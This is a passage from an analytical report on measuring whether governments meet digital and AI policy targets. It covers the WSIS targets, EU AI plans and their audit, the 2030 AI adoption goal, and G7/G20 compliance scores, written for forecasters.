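The review openly acknowledges that nobody set up formal monitoring in 2003. The UN's Economic and Social Council recommended in 2008 that the statistical partnership track progress, according to ITU's *Measuring the WSIS Targets*. ITU published the first global assessment in 2010. The partnership settled on 52 indicators in 2011 and sent countries a questionnaire to collect the data in 2013, ten years into the twelve-year target period.

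ITU blames part of the difficulty on the targets. They had a deadline but were so vague that statisticians, whom nobody had consulted when writing them, struggled to find indicators. It isn't clear how governments chose the ten targets, which covered museums but left out businesses. The reviewers later proposed businesses as an eleventh target.

Data were scarcest for the countries where progress was probably slowest. For most indicators, figures for the least developed countries were missing, and ITU warns that better-connected countries were more likely to reply. Missing data lowered countries' Agenda 2063 scores, but the summit's review left out countries without data, which made the world look better connected than it was.

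All of this could have been avoided at the time. The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's goals on poverty, health and education, date from 2000 and had the same 2015 deadline. The General Assembly asked for a progress report on them every year and a fuller one every five years, and an expert group met regularly from 2002 to prepare the data.

Because of the late start, ITU's twenty-year table of the Geneva targets lists "Lack of global data" for 2003 for seven of the ten targets. The target for research centres has no global figure for either 2003 or 2024. The table, which ITU marks as work in progress, also contains errors. It gives 16% as the share of people online in 2003, but elsewhere the same report gives that figure for 2005. It also lists 1.5 billion mobile broadband users in 2003, when fewer than 800 million people were online. Anyone using the table to compare 2003 with 2024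 should check each number first.

Where recent figures exist, they are mostly poor, given that the targets were due in 2015. In 2023, 40% of primary schools and 65% of upper secondary schools had an internet connection. About 100,000 post offices (15%) had one and 550,000 did not.

### The twenty-year review

UNCTAD's *Implementing World Summit on the Information Society Outcomes* (2025), a review by the UN's trade and development body, concludes that many of the summit's aspirations "have now been realised, and some exceeded", while others remain unfulfilled. That is fair, but it can't be turned into a rate of fulfilment. The action lines are even harder to score. When the UN officials who coordinate them met in July 2025 to report on twenty years of work, the moderator, Gitanjali Sah, said there was "no real monitoring and assessment framework" for them, according to the transcript in Digital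 Watch's *WSIS Action Lines Facilitators Meeting* (2025). She added that the ten targets did not match the action lines, and that nobody could give concrete figures for what the action line on training had achieved.

Some officials gave figures, and one set is more useful for AI than anything in the table of targets. ITU's Preetam Maloor reported that 110 countries had no national cyber security strategy in 2017 and that 67 still had none in 2024. A national cyber security strategy is a similar kind of document to a national AI strategy. Of the countries that had no strategy in 2017, 39% had written one by 2024, or about 7% of the remaining countries each year. Digital health strategies spread at a similar pace in absolute terms, from 55 countries in 2009 to 85 in 2013 by ITU's count. Both cases cover the whole world and neither involved a deadline, so a regional push with donor money might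 go faster. But they suggest it would be exceptional for every member of a large group to write a strategy within two or three years.

The General Assembly completed its own twenty-year review on 17 December 2025. Instead of replacing the expired targets itself, it asked the lead agencies to draw up a road map for each action line, including "potential targets, indicators and metrics", and to report in 2027. The UN General Assembly also asked for

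- a review of the existing indicators, due in 2027;
- a joint road map linking the summit's work to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that also covers AI, due in 2026;
- a progress report every two years, and another full review in 2035.

A task force on financing is also due to report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Any targets in the road maps will come twelve years after the old ones expired. ITU advised in 2014 that digital targets be revised about every five years, because ten is too long for such a fast-changing technology.

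In *Twenty Years On*, Payne and McDonald (2026) count the road maps as real progress and are surprised that none existed before. They are less impressed by the outcome on funding, which disappointed many developing countries. The United States, Russia and Iran dissociated themselves from parts of the text when it was adopted. The United States then withdrew from the Economic and Social Council and the UN's economic and social affairs department, both of which help review progress. The reports due in 2027 are still quite likely to be delivered, since UN staff can write them without waiting for 193 governments to act. It is much less certain that governments will then adopt the targets in them.

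### Would the internet have spread anyway?

Between 2003 and 2025, internet use grew from about an eighth of the world's population to more than two-thirds. ITU writes that the Geneva plan "has led to significant progress", which treats the plan as a cause. UNCTAD more cautiously attributes the changes to technology and "entrepreneurial vigour", and describes the summit's framework as one influence among several.

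ITU's 2014 review found that policymakers' awareness of the targets was low until at least 2010. This is strong evidence against a large effect, because the targets could hardly have influenced officials who had not heard of them. The summit could still have worked in other ways, such as by persuading ministers that the internet mattered.

A more direct approach is to test whether growth sped up after the promise, and ITU's figures allow a rough trend test. In 2000, fewer than 400 million people were online out of a little over 6 billion, or about 6.5%.

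| Period | Share of people online | Percentage points gained a year | Growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2003 | 6.5% to 12.5% | 2.0 | 24% |
| 2003 to 2013 | 12.5% to 40% | 2.8 | 12% |
| 2013 to 2024 | 40% to 68% | 2.5 | 5% |

Growth measured in percentage points sped up after Geneva, while percentage growth halved. Both columns are correct, so a supporter could cite the first measure and a sceptic the second.

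The relevant comparison is how many people would have been online without the summit, which depends on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. Continuing the gain of two percentage points a year puts 36.5% of people online in 2015, while continuing the growth of 24% a year gives an impossible 171%. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. In the standard version, the ratio of people online to people offline grows by the same percentage every year. That ratio grew by about 27% a year between 2000 and 2003, and at that pace 72% of people would have been online in 2015.

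The true figure was probably about 45%. Depending on the curve used, the summit either added eight or nine points or coincided with a shortfall of 27 points, and three years of rounded data are not enough to determine which curve is right. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because governments had already promised in the Millennium Declaration of 2000 to make the benefits of new technologies available to all.

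The summit was open to every UN member, so there is no outside group of countries to compare against when estimating the targets' effect. One could compare governments that wrote the targets into their national strategies with those that didn't, but the keener governments would probably have connected more people anyway. Another option is to look at business connections, which were not among the ten targets. In Uruguay, the share of businesses with fixed broadband rose from 43% in 2005 to 91% in 2012. In Thailand it rose only from 2% to 11%. Two countries are too few to generalize from, but Uruguay shows that fast growth was possible without a summit target.

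The Millennium Development Goals are better suited to trend tests because their data are regular, and they show how a trend test differs from checking whether a target was met. One goal was to cut child deaths by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, although governments only adopted the goals in 2000. If a country's death rate fell by 5% a year throughout, it would achieve a 72% cut and meet the target, even though the goal changed nothing. If the rate instead fell by 1% a year until 2000 and by 4% a year afterwards, the country would achieve a 51% cut and miss the target, even though progress became four times as fast once the goal existed. Something else, such as a new vaccine or more aid, could still explain that acceleration, so a trend test can rule out a large effect more convincingly than it can prove one.

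Results across the summit's own targets also suggest that progress depended partly on who paid. Mobile phones, which companies could sell at a profit, spread much faster than expected. Government websites, which are cheap, reached every country. Progress was poor on work that needed steady public money and had few paying customers. In most countries with data, fewer than 10% of teachers had training to teach basic computer skills, and most of the 19 countries that reported on their national archives had digitised less than 5% of the items. The targets also differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the plan did nothing. Governments can also help markets meet targets. ITU's *Target 1* (2014), the review's chapter on villages, recommends more competition between mobile companies and licences that require them to cover a set share of the rural population.

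If an AI strategy sets a target for how many people or firms use AI, a forecast should therefore start from the existing growth in use and add little for the effect of the strategy. That growth is almost no help in predicting whether a government will pay to meet other targets, such as training teachers or putting public records into usable form.

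## Independent audits and scoreboards of European digital and AI plans

The organisations that reviewed Agenda 2063 and the Geneva targets had also helped to run them. The European Union, by contrast, has an outside auditor, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the European Commission, the Union's executive, spends its money. The Union also has far more money and a stronger administration than other regional bodies, so its record is probably near the upper limit of what a regional plan can achieve, at least on similar tasks such as getting every member to write an AI strategy. Targets are harder to compare between regions because a richer union can set more difficult ones.

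The Commission adopted a "coordinated plan" for AI in December 2018 and a second version in 2021. Like the African Union's strategy, neither plan was binding on member states. The first contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for governments. It also set a target of €20 billion in public and private investment for 2018 to 2020, followed by €20 billion a year over the next decade. The Commission aimed to spend €1.5 billion of its own research money in the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

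The first audit of this work was the European Court of Auditors' *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024, Swedish edition). The auditors read the Commission's internal records, interviewed officials, and surveyed the 27 national authorities in charge of AI policy, 20 of which replied. They also examined ten finished research projects and a random sample of 20 companies funded by an EU-backed investment scheme for AI and blockchain.

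Five of the promises they checked are specific enough to score.

| Promise | Target | Result | Share of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public and private AI investment, 2018 to 2020 | €20 billion | Above target | Over 100% |
| EU spending on AI research, 2018 to 2020 | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion | 93% |
| EU spending on AI, 2021 and 2022 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 billion | 70% |
| National AI strategies published by June 2019 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
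| Commission actions due in 2021 or 2022 | 38 | 18 on time | 47% |

One of the five promises was fully met, so the completion rate is 20%. The attainment score is 69% if the first result counts as 100%. Five such different promises are a rough sample, but the gap between the two measures is as wide as it was for Agenda 2063.

The last row comes from an internal review that the Commission carried out in 2022. Some of that year's deadlines may not yet have passed, so some actions counted as "on time" may have been on schedule but unfinished. The Commission was on time with seven of nine actions on making AI trustworthy and useful to people, but with only five of 16 in sectors such as health, transport and farming. The first group includes rules and guidance that officials can draft themselves, which probably explains much of the difference.

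### Late budgets and undefined national shares

A late budget, rather than anything specific to AI, caused most of the €0.6 billion shortfall in 2021 and 2022. Most of the money was to come from Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, which the Union adopted only in April 2021. The first work programme followed in June, so the Commission signed very few AI grants that year. Forecasters can often predict this kind of delay, because a plan that relies on a future budget will start late if the budget does.

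Digital Europe, a programme that pays for shared facilities, also started late. By June 2023, two and a half years into the seven-year programme, the Commission had invited bids for 30% of its AI money, only slightly behind an even pace. Individual facilities were much further behind. The 2018 plan allowed €1.5 billion for sites where companies can test AI products, and the Commission had committed €111 million, or 7%. A regulation required the Commission to have a network of advice centres for businesses in place by April 2022, but most of the centres started work in January 2023.

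The European Commission disputes the spending figure. Its published reply to the audit, *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*, puts EU funding for AI in 2021 and 2022 at more than €3 billion, which would be at least 150% of the target, compared with the 70% the auditors found. The auditors added up signed grants with terms such as "machine learning" in the project title, which would leave out a crop disease project that used AI but didn't mention it in the title. The Commission counted money in its calls for proposals and labelled AI use across the whole research programme, which probably brings in projects where AI plays a small part. The target had an amount and a date, but the Commission had never specified how to measure it, so neither side is clearly wrong.

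A bigger problem with the €20 billion target was that nobody had decided how much each country should contribute. The European Court of Auditors contrasts this with the Union's climate goals, where a framework links national efforts to the joint target. Only nine of the 20 authorities that answered the survey had a multi-year target for public spending on AI. The Commission also had not documented why it chose €20 billion. Investment still passed the target for 2018 to 2020, but the Union's investment gap with the United States, which it hoped to close, more than doubled over the same period, to over €10 billion.

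### How quickly governments wrote their AI strategies

The deadline for national strategies is the most useful part of the audit for forecasting other regions' plans. The 2018 plan called for every member state to publish a strategy by June 2019, about six months later. Ten of the Union's 28 members, which then included the United Kingdom, met the deadline, but five of those ten had published before the plan existed. Of the 23 governments that still had a strategy to write, five (22%) published on time.

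By mid-2023, 19 of the 23 governments had finished their strategies, leaving only Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania without one. That is equivalent to about a third of the remaining governments finishing each year, compared with 7% a year for cyber security strategies worldwide. At the European pace, about 54% of governments starting without a strategy would have one after two years, the length of the first phase of the African Union's plan.

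The European Commission presents the same history as a success because 23 of the 27 current members adopted a strategy, "even if for some Member States with delay". That is reasonable if the aim was to get strategies written. But the count is weaker evidence that the plan caused those strategies, since AI strategies were also becoming common elsewhere.

### What an outside auditor can check

The auditors found several problems with monitoring that the Commission's own reporting would probably have missed or left out, because a self-review is unlikely to draw attention to reviews that never took place. The Commission had intended to review the plan every year, but it produced only one internal report, which did not cover what governments had done. Its research centre published comparisons of national strategies from 2020 to 2022, and then the Commission stopped the monitoring.

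Auditors can also test whether a reported result is real. Two partnerships between the Commission and industry, on robotics and big data, reported private investment of €2.5 billion and €2.3 billion, above their targets of €2.1 billion and €2 billion. The European Court of Auditors could not establish whether these figures were reliable, because they rested on an anonymised survey of the companies. In the sample of 20 companies from the investment scheme, only six were innovators in AI or blockchain. A completion rate based on documents would have counted one project on the security of self-driving cars as complete, because its plan for using its results grew from about eight pages to 117, but nobody ever brought the results to market.

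The audit also has limits. The Court audits the Commission, so its evidence on governments came mostly from 20 survey replies and interviews in Belgium, Finland and Spain. Its count of delayed actions came from the Commission's own review. It could not determine how much Europe would have invested in AI without the plans. The audit came out in May 2024, but its spending data ended in 2022, before most of the boom in generative AI.

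### Half the recommendations accepted

The Court made eight recommendations, counting sub-parts separately, and the European Commission accepted four. It agreed to

- reassess the investment targets by mid-2025;
- monitor the plan regularly from 2025;
- give small firms a single access point to the Union's AI facilities by mid-2026;
- do more by the end of 2025 to get research results used.

It rejected national investment targets, arguing that governments might all spend on the same popular areas and neglect others. It also turned down a study of whether AI companies needed a dedicated funding scheme. It rejected a system for labelling AI spending across the whole EU budget, as well as AI-specific performance indicators, mainly because of the extra reporting burden. That burden is real, but without the labels, disputes over how much the Union has spent on AI will remain hard to settle.

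The Commission conceded that the 2018 investment target "can no longer serve as a benchmark", because generative AI had pushed investment beyond the most ambitious projections. Member states' ministers agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) and called for new targets and a revision of the 2021 plan. They also sided with the Commission against prescriptive national targets, which their own governments would have had to meet.

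The target therefore lost its official standing six years early because it had become too easy to meet. Few forecasters would have anticipated this in 2018. Resolution criteria for a long-range target should state what happens if those who set it abandon it, and whether the original number still counts.

The Commission has since funded the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to do the promised monitoring, and two volumes had appeared by June 2026. The first, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a survey of member states and interviews with policymakers in 2024. It provides monitoring that was missing, but much of its information comes from the governments under review, so it is closer to a self-review than to an audit.

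The new investment target seems to have taken longer. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, which announced that volume, still described the plan as aiming for at least €20 billion a year by 2030, a figure the Commission had already called out of date. The Commission chose its network of advice centres as the single access point, but in June 2026 it still described their links to other AI facilities as under development.

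The problem behind one of the rejected recommendations has also persisted. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that the vast majority of member states now have an AI strategy, but that budgets, measurable indicators and regular evaluation remain uneven. Governments' latest digital roadmaps list measures worth €289 billion, of which about €1.4 billion is specifically for the use of AI.

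### The Digital Agenda's 101 actions

The Digital Agenda for Europe, which the Commission launched in 2010 and which has since run its full course, shows how completing actions relates to results. It had 13 headline performance targets, many of them due in 2015, and 101 actions, of which the Commission was responsible for 78 and member states for 23.

The Commission labelled each action as completed, on track, delayed or at risk of delay, and published the totals every year. An early count showed 11 actions completed. Telecompaper's *EC tracks progress on Digital Agenda goals* (2012) reported 34, and Agence Europe's *Scoreboard highlights lack of ultrafast broadband progress* reported 55 for the following year. By May 2014, 72 were complete, or 71% of all actions, according to BIDD's *The EU 2014 Digital Scoreboard*.

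*EC's Scoreboard 2014* (2014), by the European digital rights group EDRi, covers the same scoreboard but reports 95 actions as carried out. EDRi probably added actions that were on schedule to the finished ones. If so, a small misreading raised the reported completion rate from 71% to 94%. At the previous year's pace of 17 actions, the Commission would have finished nearly all of them by the end of 2015, although the last few are often the hardest.

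Less detail is available on the outcome targets. Agence Europe's *Digital scoreboard highlights need for further progress* (2015) reported that most had been achieved but "certain targets" had not. With 13 targets, that implies that between seven and 11 were met, or 54% to 85%.

| Outcome | Position | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic broadband available to everyone | Virtually everywhere by 2013 | Met |
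| 75% of people online every week by 2015 | Almost 70% in 2012; above target by the 2015 scoreboard | Met early |
| 25% of people returning official forms online | Above 25% by the 2015 scoreboard | Met early |
| 50% of people using online public services by 2015 | 47%, up from 38% five years earlier | In doubt |
| More small firms selling online | Further behind large firms than in 2010 | Poor progress |

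Agence Europe's account is more favourable than the scoreboard it covers. It lists the targets for using online public services among the year's achievements, but the European Commission's *Digital Agenda Scoreboard 2015* (2015) reports that only the smaller target, on returning forms, had been reached. It describes meeting the main target as "possible but not certain".

One rate is a poor guide to the other, although the two look similar. Of the Commission's 78 actions, 31 were legal proposals, which the Commission can complete by publishing them. In 2013, for example, it completed its part of the work on a single telecoms market by proposing measures to create one. Creating the market also required the European Parliament and national governments to agree on a law, and then companies to change how they operated. Many completed actions therefore belong to the first stages of implementation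 described earlier, while the outcome targets belong to the last.

As with the Geneva targets, outcomes also depended on trends that the actions hardly affected. Millions of small firms had to reorganise their business to sell online. The share of large companies selling online rose six percentage points in five years, and the share of small ones rose less. The Commission could have completed all 101 actions without changing these trends. A forecaster can therefore expect a capable secretariat to finish 70% or more of its own tasks, but should forecast the outcomes separately.

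### The 2030 targets and the 75% goal

The current plan, the Digital Decade, dates from 2022 and has targets for 2030. It has stronger oversight than the coordinated AI plans, with national roadmaps, yearly reports and recommendations to each country. According to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), member states addressed 64% of the 186 country recommendations issued in 2025, but only 11% led to significant policy changes and the other 53% to "some changes". A government will therefore probably respond to a recommendation, but is unlikely to change its policy significantly.

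The best-known target is for 75% of firms to use AI by 2030. The European Commission applies the same threshold to two other technologies and to the share of firms that use at least one of the three.

| Share of firms using | 2025 | Target for 2030 | Commission's forecast for 2030 | Year it expects 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 20.0% | 75% | 54% | 2035 at the earliest |
| More advanced cloud services | 46.7% | 75% | 61% | 2040 at the earliest |
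| Data analytics | 39.9% | 75% | 52% | 2047 |
| At least one of the three | 63.2% | 75% | 71.5% | 2033 |

Anyone forecasting "the 75% target" has to specify which row of the table they mean, because in 2025 the Union was exactly on its planned path on the last row but at only about half of the required 39.1% on AI alone. The current level can also be a poor guide to when a target will be met. AI is the furthest from 75%, but the Commission expects it to get there well before cloud services or data analytics because it is growing much faster.

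Raising the share of firms using AI from 20% to 75% in five years means multiplying it by 3.75, which takes growth of about 30% a year. The share grew faster than that in 2024 (67%) and 2025 (48%), but it cannot keep growing at 48% a year through 2030, because it would reach 142%.

In percentage points, the target looks much harder to reach. The Union needs 11 points a year and gained 6.5 in 2025, its best year so far. The S-shaped curve used above for the internet gives a result between those of these two methods. The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it was 0.25 in 2025 and has to reach 3 by 2030, so it must grow by 64% a year, compared with 60% in 2025.

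| Assumption from 2025 onwards | Firms using AI in 2030 | Passes 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-curve at the average pace of 2021 to 2025 (32% a year) | 50% | About 2034 |
| 6.5 percentage points a year, as in 2025 | 52.5% | 2034 |
| Commission's forecast | 54% | 2035 at the earliest |
| S-curve at the pace of 2025 (60% a year) | 72.5% | 2031 |
| Growth of 48% a year, as in 2025 | Over 100% (impossible) | 2029 |

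Most of the disagreement comes from how much weight to give the last two years. AI use barely moved between 2021 and 2023, from 7.7% to about 8%, then rose 12 points by 2025 as generative AI spread. The four-year average includes the slow period, so it probably understates the current pace. But the 2025 pace may be too fast to last, because the keenest firms adopt first. Among firms that had considered AI but decided against it, 71% told Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that they lacked expertise, and 53% were unsure of the legal consequences. The S-curve also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. If 15% never do, the 2025 pace leads to about 66% adoption in 2030 instead of 72.5%.

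The Union is still more likely to miss the target than meet it, but it could miss by much less than the Commission expects. The 2026 figure is an early test. A share of 29% or more would put the Union on course for the target, while 26% or less would fit the Commission's forecast.

The Union could reach its 75% target without firms using AI for much. A firm counts if it uses at least one AI technology, even if that is a single tool in its accounts department. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written text, and the OECD found that manufacturers mainly used AI for language and office tasks and much less in production. The Commission, however, wants businesses to use AI to raise productivity.

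The 75% target may change before 2030. The European Commission plans to review the Digital Decade targets in 2027 to take account of new technology and policy, according to its *State of the Digital Decade report* (2026). Because the Commission has already dropped one outdated AI target, a forecast made now should be tied to the 75% figure and the Eurostat survey, even if the review changes the target.

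## Compliance scores for G7, G20 and open-government commitments

Since 1996, researchers and students at the University of Toronto have graded whether the G7 (seven large, rich democracies plus the European Union) keeps its summit promises. They later extended the method to the G20, which adds countries such as China, India and Brazil. No court of auditors checks these promises, and the Toronto project is the closest substitute. Unlike the officials who score Agenda 2063, its graders do not work for the bodies they grade. They have also graded several promises on AI, which received high compliance scores.

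### How a promise becomes a percentage

Analysts first split a summit's communiqué into separate commitments. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) defines a commitment as a discrete, specific and public statement of intent that members have collectively agreed. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, analysts split a 2018 G7 promise to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI into three.

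The analysts then choose a small share of the commitments, usually about 20 for the G7, and write a grading rule for each. They search public documents and news reports for what each member did before the next summit, and grade the member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. If m is the average grade, the compliance score is (m + 1)/2, written as a percentage.

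At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity in the workplace. In *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) gave France 0 for compliance and the other seven members +1. The average is 0.875, which they round to +0.88. Adding one and halving converts this to 94%.

Partial compliance counts as 50%, so the 94% score is higher than the share of members that fully complied, which was 88%. The score also doesn't measure how much of the promised work members did. Because there are only eight members, moving one up a single grade adds about six points.

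Readers often mistake the score for a completion rate. Chaturvedi (2024), in *India meets 72% of G20 2023 goals, slips below bloc average*, reports India's compliance score as the share of commitments it achieved. The G20 analysts had graded nine commitments, so 72% means that India received four more full grades than failing ones. It could have fully complied with four, five or six of the nine, or 44% to 67%. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, made a similar mistake in 2015 when she cited a score of about 80% as a measure of which objectives the G7 "actually achieve". The Toronto group prints her remark at the front of many of its reports.

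### The record on AI

In December 2025, Kirton (2025), the director of the G7 Research Group, reported in *G7 AI Governance* that compliance averaged 92% on the AI commitments assessed since 2018, compared with 78% on all subjects since the G7 began. He concluded that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". The 92% is an average of four scores. His table leaves 2024 blank, although the group had published that year's score of 94% six months earlier. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) added two more AI scores in June 2026.

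| Summit | AI promise assessed | AI score | All commitments assessed at that summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Promote reskilling for new jobs | 75% | 76% (interim) |
| 2019 | Explore ways to advance work on AI | 100% | 79% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around a shared approach to AI | 94% | 90% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI | 100% | 96% |
| 2024 | Work for equal opportunities as AI spreads at work | 94% | 92% |
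| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | 80% |
| 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% |

The seven AI scores average 91%, so the newer results barely change Kirton's figure. His comparison with 78% is less sound, because that average goes back decades and G7 scores have mostly been higher in recent years. The average for the summits with AI scores is 85%, counting 2025 twice because it has two. This reduces AI's lead from 14 points to about six, which is how much a score rises when one of eight governments moves up a grade.

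The lead disappears when AI is grouped with other digital subjects. Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, groups them this way in a book for the 2026 Évian summit and reports average compliance of 74% on 22 commitments, just below the overall 78%. Her 74% also needs some caution, because the scores she lists for the eight members average 77%.

### Tracing the scores to their evidence

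Only some of the scores behind the 92% are easy to trace. The 100% for 2019 is in Byrd (2020), *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, with a grade and evidence for each member. The 75% for 2018 is harder to trace. The summit's AI statement is not the source of any of the 20 commitments listed in Hou, Tops and Ou (2019), *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report*, or of the five graded separately in Emorine (2020), *The G7 from Charlevoix to Biarritz*. Kirton's appendix has a working note that assigns the neighbouring commitment to an analyst in January 2025, so the group may have produced the 75% more than six years after the summit.

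The 2023 score has a similar gap. Hazra and Bisagni (2024) graded 20 commitments in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, none of them on AI, and gave the only digital commitment 94%. Scott's digital score for 2023 is 97%, the average of 94% and 100%, so the G7 Research Group probably has a separate AI assessment. For 2021, the group lists three commitments with scores of 94%, on energy, the indirect effects of COVID-19, and international cooperation. The AI commitment may be the third, because it was about rallying partners.

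A forecaster should put most weight on the scores for 2019, 2024 and 2025, which have published grades for each member, though all the scores may be right.

The arithmetic in the annual reports is mostly correct, with small errors. The 160 grades in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table for 2025 do average 80%. Their summary gives border management 94%, but the table shows full marks for all eight members. Hazra and Bisagni's table gives the 2023 interim average as 93%, but the members' scores in that table average 91%, and a later report gives 90%. These differences are too small to change any conclusion here, but they could change how a forecast question with a threshold of, say, 92% resolves.

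### Seven commitments out of 105

By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made 127 commitments on AI and quantum technology from 2018 to 2025, of which 105 were on AI. The G7 Research Group has scored seven of these 105, or one in 15. Few commitments on any subject are scored. The group scored 20 of the 653 made in 2023 (3%) and 20 of the 148 made in 2025 (14%).

These analysts choose their small sample of commitments deliberately, not at random. According to Wu and Kaur, the main criteria are breadth and relevance to the summit. A commitment should also be measurable, and members should be able to comply with it "to some degree within a year". The one-year criterion suits an annual report, but it favours promises that governments can start on quickly. Because the sample is selected this way, its scores can't be extended to the other 98 AI commitments, let alone to a five-year plan.

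The choices for 2025 show what the sample can miss. At Kananaskis, Canada, leaders promised several AI products that an outsider could check, including

- a blueprint for AI adoption by small firms;
- a toolkit for organisations that use AI;
- a network of government AI experts;
- a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year.

The analysts instead graded promises to "sustain investments" in AI adoption programmes and to "adopt AI to help build" better energy systems. A government can do much of what both promises require by continuing what it was already doing.

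Grading the products might not have lowered the score. G7 energy and environment ministers issued the work plan on 30 and 31 October 2025, two months early. The 2023 promise on generative AI also had a year-end deadline, and leaders issued a statement on the resulting Hiroshima AI process that October. Both are documents or discussions that ministers and officials can produce themselves, and the European Commission also did well on tasks of this kind. Two cases are too few for a base rate, but they are better evidence about milestones than the 88% scores are.

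### Promises that are hard to break

In 2023 G20 leaders promised to "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members the full score for compliance. The average score for the nine commitments graded that year was 85%.

Under their marking rule, a member had to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governance. But an action on governance also counted as cooperation, so one action could satisfy both parts. A verbal affirmation could be enough for cooperation, and "promote" included continuing existing efforts. A government would have failed outright only if it had not cooperated with anyone on AI for 13 months.

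The evidence for Argentina's compliance includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, joining a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024. The resolution was adopted by consensus, so any UN member could cite it as evidence, and 19 of the 20 members graded were UN members. The perfect score is good evidence that governments kept talking about AI, but it is almost no help in predicting whether they would carry out a plan that cost money.

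The G7 received its perfect score in 2019 for continuing to "explore ways" to advance work on AI. Byrd divided this commitment into four parts, such as improving understanding and sharing best practices, and required action on three of them. Some of the evidence is substantial. Canada, for example, committed 10 million Canadian dollars over five years to an AI research centre in Montreal. But Canada would have kept the commitment just as well if the centre had never influenced any policy.

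The rule for AI at work in 2024 was stricter. Full marks (+1) required at least four "strong actions", such as a retraining programme or funding for research on how AI will change jobs. One to three strong actions earned partial marks, and attending meetings counted as a weak action. A government that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion would fail. Rudolph and MacKellar counted programmes rather than measuring opportunities, so a government could score +1 for four new courses that reached a few hundred people, even if AI made hiring less fair for millions.

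Agenda 2063 shows how far such grades can differ from results. Hou and colleagues gave all eight G7 members full marks in 2018 for supporting the plan, while the African Union scored progress against the plan's 2019 targets at 32%. Both scores can be right because it is much easier to support the plan than to meet its targets.

The lowest score from the 2025 summit, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets. No member fully complied, five complied partially and three failed. Because members received different grades for a joint roadmap, the grades must measure something other than whether it exists, probably each government's contribution. The low score therefore doesn't show that concrete promises do worse. Ministers did adopt a text on critical minerals markets in October 2025. A forecast of whether the G7 will publish a particular document should be based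 on evidence about that document rather than on the compliance score.

The grades also do not show whether the summit made any difference. Analysts credit governments for actions taken after a summit, even if they would have acted anyway. Analysts sometimes cite earlier events too. Emorine's first item of evidence on Canada is a parliamentary hearing in April 2018, about seven weeks before the promise it is meant to fulfil.

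### Why final scores are usually higher

The G7 group publishes an interim report about halfway between summits and a final report just before the next one. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave the commitment on AI at work a score of 88%. The score rose to 94% in the final report because Italy moved from partial to full compliance.

Scores for the two AI commitments from Kananaskis also rose. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave 75% to the one on small firms and 81% to the one on energy, and both ended at 88%. The average for all six digital commitments from that summit rose from 83% to 91% in about five months. Across all subjects, final G7 averages since 2020 have usually been three to six percentage points above the interim ones, and the G20's score for 2024 rose from 64% to 70%.

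Much of this follows from how commitments are marked. When full marks depend on a number of actions, a government can complete them over time, and its score falls only if it reverses course. The United States did so on peace in the Middle East, going from +1 to −1 between the two 2025 reports, which lowered the score for that commitment from 94% to 81%. But a forecaster who sees an interim score should normally expect a slightly higher final one, and should not treat the rise as a sign that governments are speeding up.

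### Three readings of the 2025 scores

Of the 160 grades for Kananaskis, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. They support three different success rates.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Compliance score, with half credit for partial compliance | 80% |
| Share of grades that were full compliance | 66% |
| Commitments on which all eight members fully complied | 4 of 20, or 20% |

The last figure is the closest to a completion rate for a joint promise, though it still counts actions rather than results. It is similar to the 17% estimated above for part of Agenda 2063 and the 20% for the EU's AI promises, but this is partly a coincidence because the three tests differ.

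### The case for the method

The Toronto researchers argue that a common scale lets anyone compare members, subjects and summits over many years, and lets researchers study what makes compliance more likely. They do not present their scores as measures of results. They publish the evidence behind each grade, 671 pages of it for Kananaskis, and invite corrections. The G7 reports receive no direct funding. Wu and Kaur add that a grade of −1 need not mean a member was unwilling to comply, because some policies take longer than a year.

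The grades also vary enough between governments to be informative. On the 13 graded G20 commitments from 2024, Brazil scored 92%, while the United States scored 27% and received failing grades on eight. None of the 13 was about AI. The closest, on the transparency of digital platforms, scored 79%.

Compliance scoring is a reasonable way to grade whether governments responded to a promise, and it is more open than most official self-reviews. It becomes misleading when someone uses the score as the probability that the promise will be fulfilled.

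### Open-government commitments

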